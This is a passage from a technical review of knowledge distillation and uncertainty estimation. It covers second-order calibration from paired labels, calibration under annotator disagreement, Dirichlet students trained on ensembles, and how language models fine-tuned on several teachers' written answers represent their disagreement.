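| 2 | 0.307 | 0.349 |
| 5 (CIFAR-10H) or 4 (FER+) | 0.158 | 0.139 |
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.041 |
| 50 | 0.026 | – |

The errors fall steadily on both sets, and accuracy stays the same because the method changes only the uncertainty. But the absolute errors on CIFAR-10H are puzzling. The mean entropy of its human labels was 0.17, so estimating zero for every picture should have given a mean error of only 0.17. On FER+, the mean entropy was 0.6, which fits the error with one label.

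The split between the two kinds of uncertainty also looked sensible. The CIFAR-10H pictures with the most ignorance relative to ambiguity mainly showed objects from odd angles or in tight crops, and people recognised these objects easily. The most ambiguous pictures were mostly of poor quality.

### Letting the model see one answer first

Ahdritz and colleagues built on a method for k = 2. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model to predict two people's answers to the same question, and let it see the first answer while it predicts the second. A model that already knows the answer distribution gains nothing from this "cheating". One that doesn't know it can improve its second prediction. For an answer y, the estimated variance is

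V(y) = p₁(y) × (p₂(y | y) − p₁(y)),

where p₁(y) is the probability of y as the first answer and p₂(y | y) is its probability as the second answer once the model has seen y as the first. With the ambiguous scans, seeing "cast" leaves the probability of "cast" at 0.5, so V is zero. With the clear scans it rises to 1, so V is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. These are the variances that the table of pairs implies.

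Johnson and colleagues prove that a model calibrated in the ordinary sense on pairs of answers is also second-order calibrated. This means that its probabilities are right on average, and so are its estimates of how far the true probabilities vary around them. Developers can therefore use familiar training methods, provided they have two answers to each question. Once trained, the model writes an answer, treats it as an expert's, and checks how much more likely it would then be to give that answer again, so it doesn't need an answer from a real expert at this stage.

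They also applied this to a small language model that they trained on true statements about the digits of π. When asked about a digit, the model might answer "That's an even number" or spell the digit out, so a correct statement could have a low probability because many others were also correct. They measured confidence as p₁(y)/p₂(y | y), which is the statement's probability divided by its probability after the model has seen it. If seeing the statement raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the confidence is 0.25. If seeing it makes no difference, the confidence is 1, however unlikely the wording. Filtering answers by this measure let the model give more answers, with fewer false ones, than filtering by probability or by agreement among repeated samples.

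Second-order calibration needs paired answers, but the number required grows at the same rate as for ordinary calibration. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, studied how accurately n pairs can measure a model's second-order calibration error on yes-or-no questions. They add a little random noise to the model's outputs, because without some smoothing or grouping the measurement error may not shrink as n grows. With the noise, it shrinks at about 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, and they prove that no method can do better than 1/√n. Halving the error therefore takes roughly four times as many pairs. Sorting outputs into a fixed number of groups also gives a rate of 1/√n, so their advance is avoiding fixed groups.

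The pairs can also correct an existing model. In one simulation, Ciosek and colleagues averaged 20 poorly trained networks. The networks' disagreement had a correlation of only 0.10 with their true ignorance, but recalibrating on 20,000 pairs raised the correlation to 0.74 and lowered the second-order calibration error from 0.37 to 0.04.

The task in one test with real labels was to find texts about the weather whose sentiment two new workers would disagree about. Correcting both the mean and the variance found 46 disagreements per 100 texts checked, compared with 31 when correcting only the mean and 50 with a perfect ranking. The researchers chose the texts and constructed the scores to make the variance matter, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other tasks.

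### Do several teachers supply such labels?

These results suggest an argument for training on several teachers:

1. Without assumptions about the data, a student needs at least two answers to the same question to separate ambiguity from ignorance.
2. Several teachers give several answers to the same question.
3. Their answers are independent draws from the question's true answer distribution.
4. The student learns from the answers to a question together.
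5. So the student can learn to separate ambiguity from ignorance.

The X-ray example supports the need for two answers, though background knowledge can sometimes replace them. For example, a bridge has only one opening date, whatever the teachers say. The developer decides whether the student learns from the answers together. In ordinary distillation it does not, because the loss depends only on the average answer. If the student cannot tell the scans apart, ten pairs of answers that agree, five of them on "cast", give it the same average as ten pairs that differ.

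Independence between the teachers' answers is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose every scan is ambiguous, but the second doctor has read the first doctor's opinion and always repeats it. The two then always agree, as they would on clear scans, so the student treats the ambiguity as a gap in its own knowledge. Careless answers cause the opposite error. If two doctors each misread 10% of clear scans at random, they disagree on 18% of them, and the student treats that disagreement as ambiguity.

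Doctors can meet the condition if the researcher draws two at random for each scan and they work separately. The condition can fail if the same two doctors read every scan. One might recommend a cast for every ambiguous scan and the other for none, so they would always disagree on those scans. The formula above would then give a variance of 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. A variance can't be negative, so this result would at least reveal the problem. Similar training can also lead experts to make the same mistakes. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) allows for this with a model in which similar experts share a source of random variation.

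Even when doctors label independently, their labels show only what doctors think. If they all overlook the same kind of fracture, every pair agrees and the scan looks clear. Ahdritz and colleagues note that a health outcome occurs only once per patient, so it cannot provide repeated labels.

Repeated answers from one language model are easy to collect, and they are independent if the developer samples each one afresh. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest distillation as a source of repeated labels for this reason. But the answers come from the model's distribution, not the world's. Suppose a teacher answers "1912" 70% of the time and "1915" 30% of the time because it does not know when a bridge opened. Two of its answers differ 42% of the time, and a student trained on the pairs would mistake the teacher's ignorance for ambiguity in the question.

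Using different models avoids relying on one model's distribution, but models trained on much the same data make correlated errors, so they are not independent. Johnson and colleagues measured the effect of this on CIFAR-10H. They trained eight networks of the same design on the same data and used the variance of the networks' predictions to estimate ignorance. They compared this estimate with the actual squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the shares of people who gave each label. They repeated the test on a harder version of the dataset with extra classes and scrambled pictures.

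| Method | Estimated, CIFAR-10H | True, CIFAR-10H | Estimated, harder version | True, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Best pair-predicting network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The eight networks' disagreement revealed about a quarter of their error on the original pictures but less than a tenth on the harder ones, where their error almost tripled and their disagreement did not increase. Such networks differ only through randomness in training, so their disagreement cannot reveal errors they all make because of their shared data or design. Models from different companies differ in more ways and might disagree more, but this experiment did not include them.

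When teacher models disagree about a fact, the disagreement reflects ignorance. A student model that handles their answers like those of independent doctors would wrongly treat the question as ambiguous. The teachers' answers can still show which factual questions are hard, but someone must already know that each question has one right answer.

### People as teachers

CIFAR-10H comes close to meeting the independence condition. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, recruited 2,571 people online, who each labelled 200 pictures, giving 511,400 judgements, or about 51 per picture. These are nearly the labels the argument requires if the question is what a random online worker would call a picture.

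Peterson and colleagues trained networks of eight designs on either the standard hard labels or the full distribution of human labels. Training on the human labels raised accuracy on new pictures from 83.5% to 84.5% and lowered cross-entropy against the standard labels from 0.7 to 0.5. On pictures of related but unfamiliar kinds, such as zebras for "horse", accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4% and cross-entropy fell from 2.9 to 1.8. Networks trained on the human labels were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. This suggests better discrimination, which label smoothing tends to worsen.

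Any soft targets might have helped, so Peterson and colleagues also compared several kinds of label. The table shows the results for VGG, one of the eight designs, which they first trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and then trained further with the labels listed. Lower cross-entropy is better.

| Labels in further training | Cross-entropy with human labels | Cross-entropy with standard labels |
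|---|---|---|
| Standard hard labels | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Standard labels with mixup | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Average human labels for the category | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Human labels for the picture | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Hard labels sampled from people's answers | 0.35 | 0.21 |

Category averages give every cat the same soft target, much like label smoothing with better-chosen alternatives. They brought the network closer to human judgement, and labels specific to each picture brought it closer still, so the network learned which pictures people disagree about and did not just become less confident in general. Sampled hard labels worked about as well as soft ones, as expected if training on many hard targets is equivalent to training on their average. In this test, the human labels helped the network predict disagreement, but none of them improved its fit to the standard labels.

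Peterson and colleagues compared their approach with ordinary distillation and warned that the similarities a teacher network learns are not guaranteed to be correct. People's labels don't guarantee correct similarities either, but they are the standard when the aim is to predict human judgement.

### Calibration when annotators disagree

Calibration measures need a right answer for each question. Where people legitimately disagree, researchers usually use the majority's answer, which can penalise a model for matching the split among annotators. If 70% of annotators agree on a label for each question, a model that gives that label a probability of 70% is scored as right every time. Its accuracy is then 100% and its confidence 70%, so its ECE is 0.30.

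*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) demonstrated this on ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the question was whether a woman who "crafts a design on a loom" is sewing, and the votes split 35, 31 and 34. A perfect predictor of the votes had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary language classifier. The ChaosNLI sentences were chosen because earlier annotators had nearly split on them, so the penalty would be smaller on typical questions.

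Baan and colleagues proposed comparing the model's probabilities f with the human shares π on each question instead. Their strictest measure is the total variation distance,

½ Σ |fₖ − πₖ|,

which is zero only if the two match for every label. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The number of very poor matches fell, and so did the number of nearly perfect ones. Going by ECE alone, a developer would have thought the problem almost solved.

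Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, compute ECE by scoring each prediction against the label of a randomly drawn annotator. A model that gives 70% to the label that 70% of annotators choose is then right 70% of the time, so it counts as well calibrated. In a small simulation with one ambiguous group of questions, temperature scaling on majority labels lowered the usual ECE from 0.033 to 0.011 but raised the annotator-based ECE from 0.063 to 0.096, because it made the model more confident on questions that divided the annotators.

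The remedy is to calibrate on the annotators' own labels. For one CIFAR-10H network, this raised the best temperature from 2.03 to 3.18. Tao and colleagues found that one randomly chosen annotation per question worked as well as the full distribution. One label is enough to make the average probability right, but the X-ray example needs two because it separates the reasons for doubt. Tao and colleagues' methods also leave the model unchanged. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), which concerns judging the severity of cyberbullying, raises the related question of how much of the benefit of annotators' disagreement requires retraining.

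Tao and colleagues also argue that calibration on majority labels leaves more overconfidence where annotators disagree more. Their proof assumes that the model's confidence is roughly unrelated to the disagreement, which is not always true. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) reports that, on three datasets, models trained only on majority votes were less confident where annotators disagreed more. A classifier can evidently pick up some of the disagreement even when its training labels don't record it. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) did not find this pattern in six models, including Claude Opus 5, that rated the politeness of 498 texts. The correlation between a model's stated confidence and the spread of five annotators' scores was at most 0.14 in size, and in the only significant cases the model was more confident where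 annotators disagreed more.

How much people disagree also depends on whom the researcher asks. Suppose half of the annotators come from a group where everyone finds a remark rude, and half from a group where nobody does. Two annotators picked at random disagree half the time, so the remark looks ambiguous, but two from the same group always agree. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that a single human distribution for each question is a simplification and may represent none of the groups within it.

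A later paper, *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024), argues that one set of probabilities cannot express both how people's answers vary and how likely the model is to be wrong. A uniform prediction could mean that every answer is reasonable or that the model has no basis for choosing among them. The paper recommends using the probabilities to represent human variation and estimating the chance of error separately, for instance with a second model trained to predict the first one's mistakes.

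## Students that predict how much the teachers disagree

A student trained on the teachers' average prediction has the same target, 50%, whether all ten teachers give "yes" a probability of 50% or five give it 0% and five give it 100%. Averaging discards the individual probabilities that would distinguish these cases.

*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) keeps information about how much the teachers disagree by training the student to predict the spread of their probabilities as well as the average. The student outputs a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities.

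### Fitting a Dirichlet to the teachers

A Dirichlet has one positive parameter aₖ for each possible answer. The density it gives to a set of probabilities p is proportional to

Π pₖ^(aₖ − 1).

Let A be the sum of the parameters, also called the total concentration. The mean probability of answer k is aₖ/A, which the student uses as its ordinary prediction. A larger A concentrates the distribution more tightly around that mean. An ordinary classifier computes numbers that could serve as the parameters, the exponentials of its raw scores, but it loses A when it divides them by their total.

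For M teachers that give answer k the probabilities tᵢₖ, the student's loss on one question is

L = −ln Γ(A) + Σₖ ln Γ(aₖ) − Σₖ (aₖ − 1) · (1/M) Σᵢ ln tᵢₖ,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to all positive numbers. This is the negative log-likelihood of the teachers' probabilities. The teachers enter it through their average log probability, which depends on how much they differ. If every teacher gives "yes" 0.5, the average log is −0.69. If half give it 0.01 and half 0.99, the average probability is still 0.5 but the average log is −2.31.

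With two possible answers, the variance of the probability of "yes" is m(1 − m)/(A + 1), where m is its mean. In the X-ray example, ignorance was this variance divided by m(1 − m), which here is 1/(A + 1). The table shows the Dirichlets that minimise the loss for three groups of teachers, all with a mean of 0.5.

| Teachers' probabilities of "yes" | Fitted parameters | A | Ignorance according to the Dirichlet | Ignorance according to the teachers' spread |
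|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half 0.45, half 0.55 | 50 and 50 | 100 | 1% | 1% |
| Half 0.20, half 0.80 | 1.3 and 1.3 | 2.6 | 27% | 36% |
| Half 0.01, half 0.99 | 0.24 and 0.24 | 0.49 | 67% | 96% |

The Dirichlet separates agreement from disagreement, but it fits poorly when the teachers split into two opposed groups. In the middle row it has a single peak centred on 0.5, a probability that no teacher gave. In the last row it concentrates near 0 and 1, but it still counts a third of the uncertainty as ambiguity.

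### Results on pictures

Malinin and colleagues trained 100 networks on each of three image datasets and distilled each ensemble in both ways. The teachers' probabilities were often close to 0 or 1, far from where an untrained student's Dirichlet distribution starts, so the researchers raised the temperature for both the teachers and the student, then gradually lowered it to 1 during training.

| Pictures | ECE, single network | ECE, ensemble | ECE, student of the average | ECE, Dirichlet student |
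|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.026 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.093 | 0.012 | 0.082 | 0.049 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.183 | 0.038 | 0.148 | 0.072 |

The Dirichlet student had a lower ECE but a slightly worse log loss every time. Its advantage in ECE depended on the training pictures. When both CIFAR-100 students also learned from the teachers' predictions on CIFAR-10 pictures, the ECE of the student trained on the teachers' average prediction fell to 0.019, while the Dirichlet student's rose to 0.056. On TinyImageNet, the same addition made little difference.

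The benefit was clearer in detecting unfamiliar pictures. The AUROC is the chance that a model is more uncertain about an unfamiliar picture than about a familiar one. For CIFAR-100 networks shown photographs of scenes, it was 0.74 for the student trained on the teachers' average answer, 0.84 for the Dirichlet student's estimate of ignorance and 0.88 for the ensemble's.

A Dirichlet student can only learn about teacher disagreement that appears in its training data. In a test on artificial data, the student's estimate of its uncertainty from lack of knowledge was low far from its training examples until Malinin and colleagues added distant points on which the teachers disagreed.

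### Thousands of possible answers

The original loss stops working when there are many possible answers. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, could not get it to start converging on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. This happens because the loss depends on the logarithms of the probabilities, and a fall from 0.000001 to 0.0000001 changes the logarithm as much as a fall from 0.5 to 0.05. Almost all of the 1,000 classes have tiny probabilities, so training concentrates on implausible answers.

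Their remedy is to summarise the teachers in a single "proxy" Dirichlet and train the student to match that. Its mean is the teachers' average t̄, and for K possible answers its concentration is

B = (K − 1) / (2D),

where D is the average of KL(t̄ ‖ tᵢ) over the teachers. They then add 1 to every parameter of both the proxy and the student, which stabilises training, and minimise the reverse KL divergence between the two. For the teachers at 0.45 and 0.55, B is 99.5, almost the same as the fitted 100. For those at 0.01 and 0.99 it is 0.31, but adding 1 gives parameters of about 1.15 each. That is a nearly flat distribution, in which the two camps have disappeared.

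On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the student that learned the average of ten networks and the Dirichlet student both had an ECE of 0.016. On drawings and other artistic versions of the same objects, both were right 37% of the time, but the ECE was 0.161 for the student that learned the average and 0.118 for the Dirichlet student. This is better evidence than the CIFAR results, because a student that was merely less confident about everything should also have had a different ECE on the ordinary photographs.

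Ryabinin and colleagues also distilled ten English-to-German translation models with a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens into one student, then gave it French sentences. The student's total uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.16 for detecting French, so it was usually more certain about French than about English. Its predicted disagreement did better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.74 for the ensemble.

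Proxy training can reduce accuracy. In *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the CIFAR-100 teachers were 81.4% accurate and the proxy-trained student 67.6%. A set of small students, each copying one teacher, reached 79.3%, but had a higher ECE than the proxy-trained student (0.129 against 0.074). The paper's method, which replaces the Dirichlet with a Gaussian model of the teachers' raw scores, reached 79.7% with an ECE of 0.095.

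### Language models that classify texts

*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) extends the use of Dirichlet students to large language models. Teachers and students were all versions of Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One teacher ensemble combined the model's answers to about 10 to 20 differently worded prompts for each text, with the weight of each answer chosen using a small labelled set. The other, the Laplace ensemble, was made by fine-tuning the model and drawing 10,000 plausible sets of parameters around the result.

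The students classified Amazon reviews and film reviews (SST2) as positive or negative, sorted YouTube comments into two classes, and assigned questions from Yahoo Answers to ten topics. They had 10,000 training texts for each task except YouTube, which had 1,100. The softmax student learned from the teachers' average prediction, and the Dirichlet student learned from their separate predictions, using Malinin and colleagues' loss. The Dirichlet student was 11 to 36 times faster than the prompt ensemble because it reads each text only once.

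| Teachers and task | ECE, teachers | ECE, softmax | ECE, Dirichlet | Accuracy, teachers | Accuracy, softmax | Accuracy, Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, Amazon | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 95.9% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| Prompts, SST2 | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 95.5% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Prompts, YouTube | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.097 | 87.5% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| Prompts, Yahoo | 0.194 | 0.123 | 0.042 | 59.3% | 60.9% | 61.0% |
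| Laplace, Amazon | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 97.3% | 96.5% | 96.6% |
| Laplace, SST2 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 96.1% | 96.4% | 96.1% |
| Laplace, YouTube | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.021 | 93.2% | 92.9% | 93.2% |
| Laplace, Yahoo | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 71.7% | 73.1% | 73.2% |

The Dirichlet student had the lowest ECE on three of the four tasks with the prompt ensemble, but the softmax student beat the Dirichlet student on three of the four with the Laplace ensemble. The large gap on Yahoo is also less certain than it looks, since the softmax student's ECE of 0.123 is a mean of three runs with a standard deviation of 0.071.

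Several students were better calibrated than their teachers, which could not happen if they had copied them perfectly. Nemani and colleagues conclude that transferred knowledge alone cannot explain this. They point to early stopping and, in part, to the restraining effect of the Dirichlet form. After each pass through the training texts, they measured the student's log loss on the known labels and kept the version with the lowest loss, so the labels helped select the student even though they were not part of the training loss.

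The Yahoo figures support this explanation. The prompt ensemble was right 59% of the time, but its log loss was 2.17, hardly better than the 2.30 of a model that gives each of the ten topics a 10% probability. It must have been very confident in many wrong answers. Its students were trained for only one pass, and they were probably better calibrated because they hadn't fully learned to imitate it.

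Another of their tests suggests that students could be well calibrated without learning where the teachers disagreed. Using the Laplace ensemble, they fixed A at five times the number of classes for every text, so a student's output could not indicate more ignorance about one text than another. The ECE fell from 0.019 to 0.003 on SST2 and from 0.021 to 0.018 on YouTube, but rose on the other two tasks. These were single runs, so the small YouTube difference means little.

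The prompt ensemble's poor result on YouTube may be due to a limit on how confident the student could be. Nemani and colleagues compute each parameter as 1 plus a positive number, and the parameters' total, A, was never above about 12 on the YouTube test texts. The less likely class always gets at least 1 of that total, so the student could not give any answer a probability much above 11/12, or 92%. To match its 90% accuracy, its confidence would have had to be near that limit on almost every text, so it was probably underconfident. The wording of the student's own prompt also affected its ECE, which was 0.048 and 0.079 with two other prompts from the ensemble instead of 0.097.

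These results don't isolate the effect of having several teachers. The study compares its two kinds of student only with each other and with the full ensembles. Isolating the effect would require comparing them with a student trained on the answers from a single prompt and a student trained with label smoothing. The teachers were also all the same model with different prompts or slightly different weights, so they shared most of that model's errors.

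### Unfamiliar texts

Nemani and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty of the prompt ensemble and the students trained on Amazon reviews could be used to identify texts from the other three sources. The table gives the AUROC for each kind of uncertainty.

| Unfamiliar texts | Teachers, total | Teachers, ignorance | Softmax, total | Dirichlet, total | Dirichlet, ignorance | Dirichlet, ambiguity |
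|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| YouTube | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Yahoo | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The Dirichlet student detected unfamiliar texts better than its teachers did, but it attributed its uncertainty to the wrong cause. Uncertainty about unfamiliar texts should come from ignorance, and the teachers' estimate of ignorance was their best detector. The student's best detector on YouTube and Yahoo was its estimate of ambiguity. On YouTube comments, estimated ignorance made up about a third of the teachers' total uncertainty (0.08 of 0.25) but about a twentieth of the student's (0.03 of 0.60). A user who relied on the student's split would conclude that more training data would hardly help.

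The perfect score on Yahoo is partly an artefact of the number of classes. Entropy can reach 2.30 with Yahoo's ten topics but only 0.69 with Amazon's two classes. The student's average entropy on Yahoo was 2.16, which is higher than any Amazon review could score.

### Does a Dirichlet measure ignorance?

Most Dirichlet models are trained without teachers. In evidential deep learning, a network learns to predict a Dirichlet from ordinary training data, usually with one correct label per question. The X-ray example suggests why this should fail, since single labels aren't enough to distinguish a group of ambiguous questions from a mix of clear questions with different answers.

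Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, set a standard for what the Dirichlet should match. Imagine collecting the training data afresh many times and training an ordinary model on each set. The spread of these models' predictions on a question is the ignorance that comes from having limited data. They prove that the usual losses do not aim at this spread:

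- If the loss scores only the Dirichlet's mean prediction, every Dirichlet with the same mean does equally well, so A is arbitrary.
- If the loss averages the score over the whole Dirichlet, one of the best solutions is a spike at a single set of probabilities, which leaves no ignorance at all.
- Developers often add a penalty that pulls the Dirichlet towards a flat one. This sets a budget for the total uncertainty on the training data, and the developer's choice of penalty weight fixes its size.

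Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, work out what a large family of these methods learns. For a penalty weight λ and true answer probabilities ηₖ, the target is

aₖ = 1 + ηₖ/λ,

so A is always K + 1/λ. With two answers and λ = 0.01, A is 102 and ignorance is about 1% of the uncertainty. With λ = 0.1, A is 12 and ignorance is about 8%. The amount of training data does not appear in the formula, although more data ought to reduce ignorance. When they trained real networks on growing amounts of data, accuracy rose and the estimated ignorance barely moved. Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, had already found that evidential training ties ambiguity and ignorance together, and they suspected the same penalty.

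One defence treats evidential learning as a heuristic rather than an exact measure of uncertainty. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) accepts that the theoretical optimum is a spike, and relies on an entropy penalty and early stopping to keep the model from collapsing to it. This is reasonable when inputs only need to be ranked by uncertainty, as in detecting unfamiliar ones. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) derives the training objective from a standard method of approximate Bayesian inference and proves a bound on the model's error on new data. The bound does not answer the objection, because a model can predict well on new data while its estimate of epistemic uncertainty is wrong.

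Shen and colleagues offer a better reply by distilling a real ensemble, whose separate predictions give the student evidence of the spread. In their tests, students of ensembles detected unfamiliar pictures and wrong answers better than the other Dirichlet models did, especially on CIFAR-100. They also trained teachers on different random subsets of the data, which comes close to Jürgens and colleagues' standard, and the student's estimated ignorance did shrink as the data grew. The drawback is having to train many teachers.

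The criticism of evidential learning therefore does not directly apply to Dirichlet students trained on several teachers' answers. However, such a student's uncertainty estimates can only be as informative as the disagreement they copy, which does not reveal errors that all the teachers share.

### From fixed labels to written answers

A Dirichlet distribution needs a fixed list of possible answers, which a question such as "When did the bridge open?" doesn't have. Ryabinin and colleagues avoided this problem by treating each token as a choice from the vocabulary, but teachers who agree on the date can still disagree about the next word. A developer who wants to measure disagreement about the date has to group the answers by meaning first.

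The loss also needs each teacher's probabilities. As with the logarithmic pool, teachers that give only an answer are a problem, because every other answer then has a probability of zero. The developer could replace zero with a small number, but A would depend on the number chosen. If half the teachers write one date and half write the other, using 0.01 gives an A of 0.49, and using 0.001 gives about 0.3.

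In *Dist2ill*, Zhao, Tsang and colleagues (2025) use another method for questions with no fixed list of answers. They sample many solutions to each mathematics problem from a model, group equivalent final answers, and keep the most frequent ones plus a category for "others". The same model then learns to write several candidate answers in one response, and a small added network learns to predict each candidate's share of the samples. On a set of 500 problems, a model with 4 billion parameters trained this way had an ECE of 0.090 from a single response, compared with 0.164 when one ordinary answer was treated as certain and 0.032 when 100 answers were sampled.

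This student learns from its own samples, not from different teachers, and it learns one probability per answer, so it cannot separate ambiguity from ignorance. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) aims to measure ignorance in generated text, using a family of small models to approximate the different versions of a large model that its training data would support. Both methods compute uncertainty as a number alongside the text, so a reader sees it only if the developer displays it or trains the model to put it into words.

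## Fine-tuning a language model on several teachers' written answers

When developers have the teachers' written answers but not their probabilities, the student model can learn about disagreement among the teachers only from differences between those answers.

### What an ideal student learns

Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, write out the ideal objective for one teacher. If the teacher gives question x the answer y with probability t(y | x), the student should minimise

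− Σ t(y | x) log s(y | x),

where the sum runs over every possible text. Nobody can compute that sum, so developers sample one answer y* from the teacher and minimise −log s(y* | x) instead. Averaged over many samples, the two losses are equal.

Now suppose there are several teachers and teacher i supplies a share wᵢ of the answers to every kind of question. The expected loss is the cross-entropy with the mixture

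m(y | x) = Σ wᵢ tᵢ(y | x),

and the student minimises it by writing each text exactly as often as the mixture does. This is the linear pool again, this time over whole texts, because training on the teachers' own text amounts to minimising the forward KL divergence.

In the bridge example, an ideal student therefore answers "1912" 70% of the time and "1915" 30% of the time, and words each answer as confidently as the teachers who gave it. If the three teachers who favour 1915 all write "probably 1915", the student hedges only when it gives that date. The hedge reflects those teachers' own doubt, not their disagreement with the other seven.

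A language model has to produce this mixture one token at a time. If h is the text so far and z is the next token, the ideal probability is

m(z | h, x) = Σ vᵢ tᵢ(z | h, x), with vᵢ proportional to wᵢ tᵢ(h | x).

By Bayes' rule, vᵢ is the probability that teacher i wrote the text so far. As the answer gets longer, the weight shifts towards the teachers most likely to have written it.

The teachers' wording affects where in an answer the student's uncertainty appears. If all ten teachers begin "The bridge opened in", the opening doesn't indicate which date will follow, and the student assigns 0.7 and 0.3 to the two dates. Its mean confidence in the date it writes is 0.58, and it is right 58% of the time. If the seven teachers who give one date instead begin "It opened in", while the other three begin "The bridge opened in", the student's first word determines the date. The student still writes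 the same dates in the same proportions, so it is still right 58% of the time, but its confidence measured at the date would be 1, an overconfidence gap of 0.42.

### How decoding hides the split

Many programs use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The student then answers "1912" every time, just as it would if all ten teachers had agreed. Lowering the sampling temperature has a similar but milder effect. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.84 and 0.16.

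Greedy decoding does not always give the majority's answer either. Suppose four teachers write "In 1915", three write "It opened in 1912" and three write "The bridge opened in 1912". The most probable first word is "In", and only 1915 can follow it, so greedy decoding gives 1915 although six of the ten teachers said 1912.

The teachers' decoding matters as much as the student's. Suppose ten teachers each assign 60% probability to 1912 and 40% to 1915. If they sample their answers, about four of the ten will say 1915. If they decode greedily, all ten will say 1912, which hides their uncertainty. In a related result from *Distillation Scaling Laws*, students trained on a single teacher's full distribution were calibrated against the actual next tokens in the data, but students trained on its most probable token were not.

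### How blends arise

Suppose a question asks where and when an engineer built her first bridge. One teacher always answers "Lyon, 1912", another always answers "Lille, 1915", and each supplies half of the training answers. Once an ideal student has written "Lyon", it gives the second teacher zero weight, because that teacher never writes "Lyon". The student therefore always continues with "1912" rather than "1915".

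An imperfect student can combine one teacher's city with the other teacher's year. It might learn how common each city and each year is without learning which belong together. It would then write all four combinations equally often, so half of its answers would match neither teacher. If one of the two teachers is right, this student is right a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for an ideal student. Counting repeated answers would not reveal the problem, because each combination makes up 25% of the answers and the student is right 25% of the time, so its overconfidence gap is zero.

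Real students probably fall between these extremes, and long answers give them more chances to go wrong. If a student switches to the other teacher's account with probability ε between one fact and the next, an answer with k facts stays with one teacher with probability

(1 − ε)^(k − 1).

With ε = 0.1, that is 90% for two facts and 39% for ten.

Some training methods produce blends even if the student learns perfectly. For example, a developer who has the teachers' probabilities might average them with fixed weights at every token. If the second teacher would continue an answer that begins "Lyon" with "1915", because it gives that year whatever the city, the student learns to give "1915" a probability of 50% after "Lyon", and half of its answers are blends. Training on whole texts avoids this because the weight on each teacher changes as the answer unfolds.

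Merging the teachers' answers before training can also produce a target answer that no teacher gave. Suppose that two of seven teachers say "Lyon, 1912", two say "Lyon, 1913" and three say "Lille, 1915". The most common city is Lyon and the most common year is 1915, so an editor who merges fact by fact gets "Lyon, 1915". Choosing the most common complete answer gives "Lille, 1915", although four of the seven teachers said Lyon.

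If one teacher is reliable about places and the other about dates, a blend such as "Lyon, 1915" may be the best answer available. But a reader could not tell from the student's text that it had combined two accounts.

### Four ways to prepare the answers

Developers can turn the teachers' answers into training text in at least four ways. The table shows what an ideal student would learn from each in the bridge example.

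| Training text for each question | Repeated answers | What a single answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, from a randomly chosen teacher | Split 7 to 3 | One date, as firmly as that teacher gave it |
| All ten answers | Split 7 to 3 | One date, as firmly as that teacher gave it |
| The majority's answer or a merged one | All the same | One date or a blend, with no sign of the split |
| A report of the disagreement | All the same | Both dates and roughly how the teachers divided |

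Training on one answer per question has the same expected loss as training on all ten, but the choice matters if the student memorises its training questions. Such a student becomes certain of the answer it saw if it sees only one, whereas if it sees all ten it learns how the answers were divided. Using all ten requires ten times as much text, or a tenth as many questions for the same amount of text. A student that sees one answer per question can still learn from patterns across questions, such as how often the teachers' answers match the date it already finds most likely.

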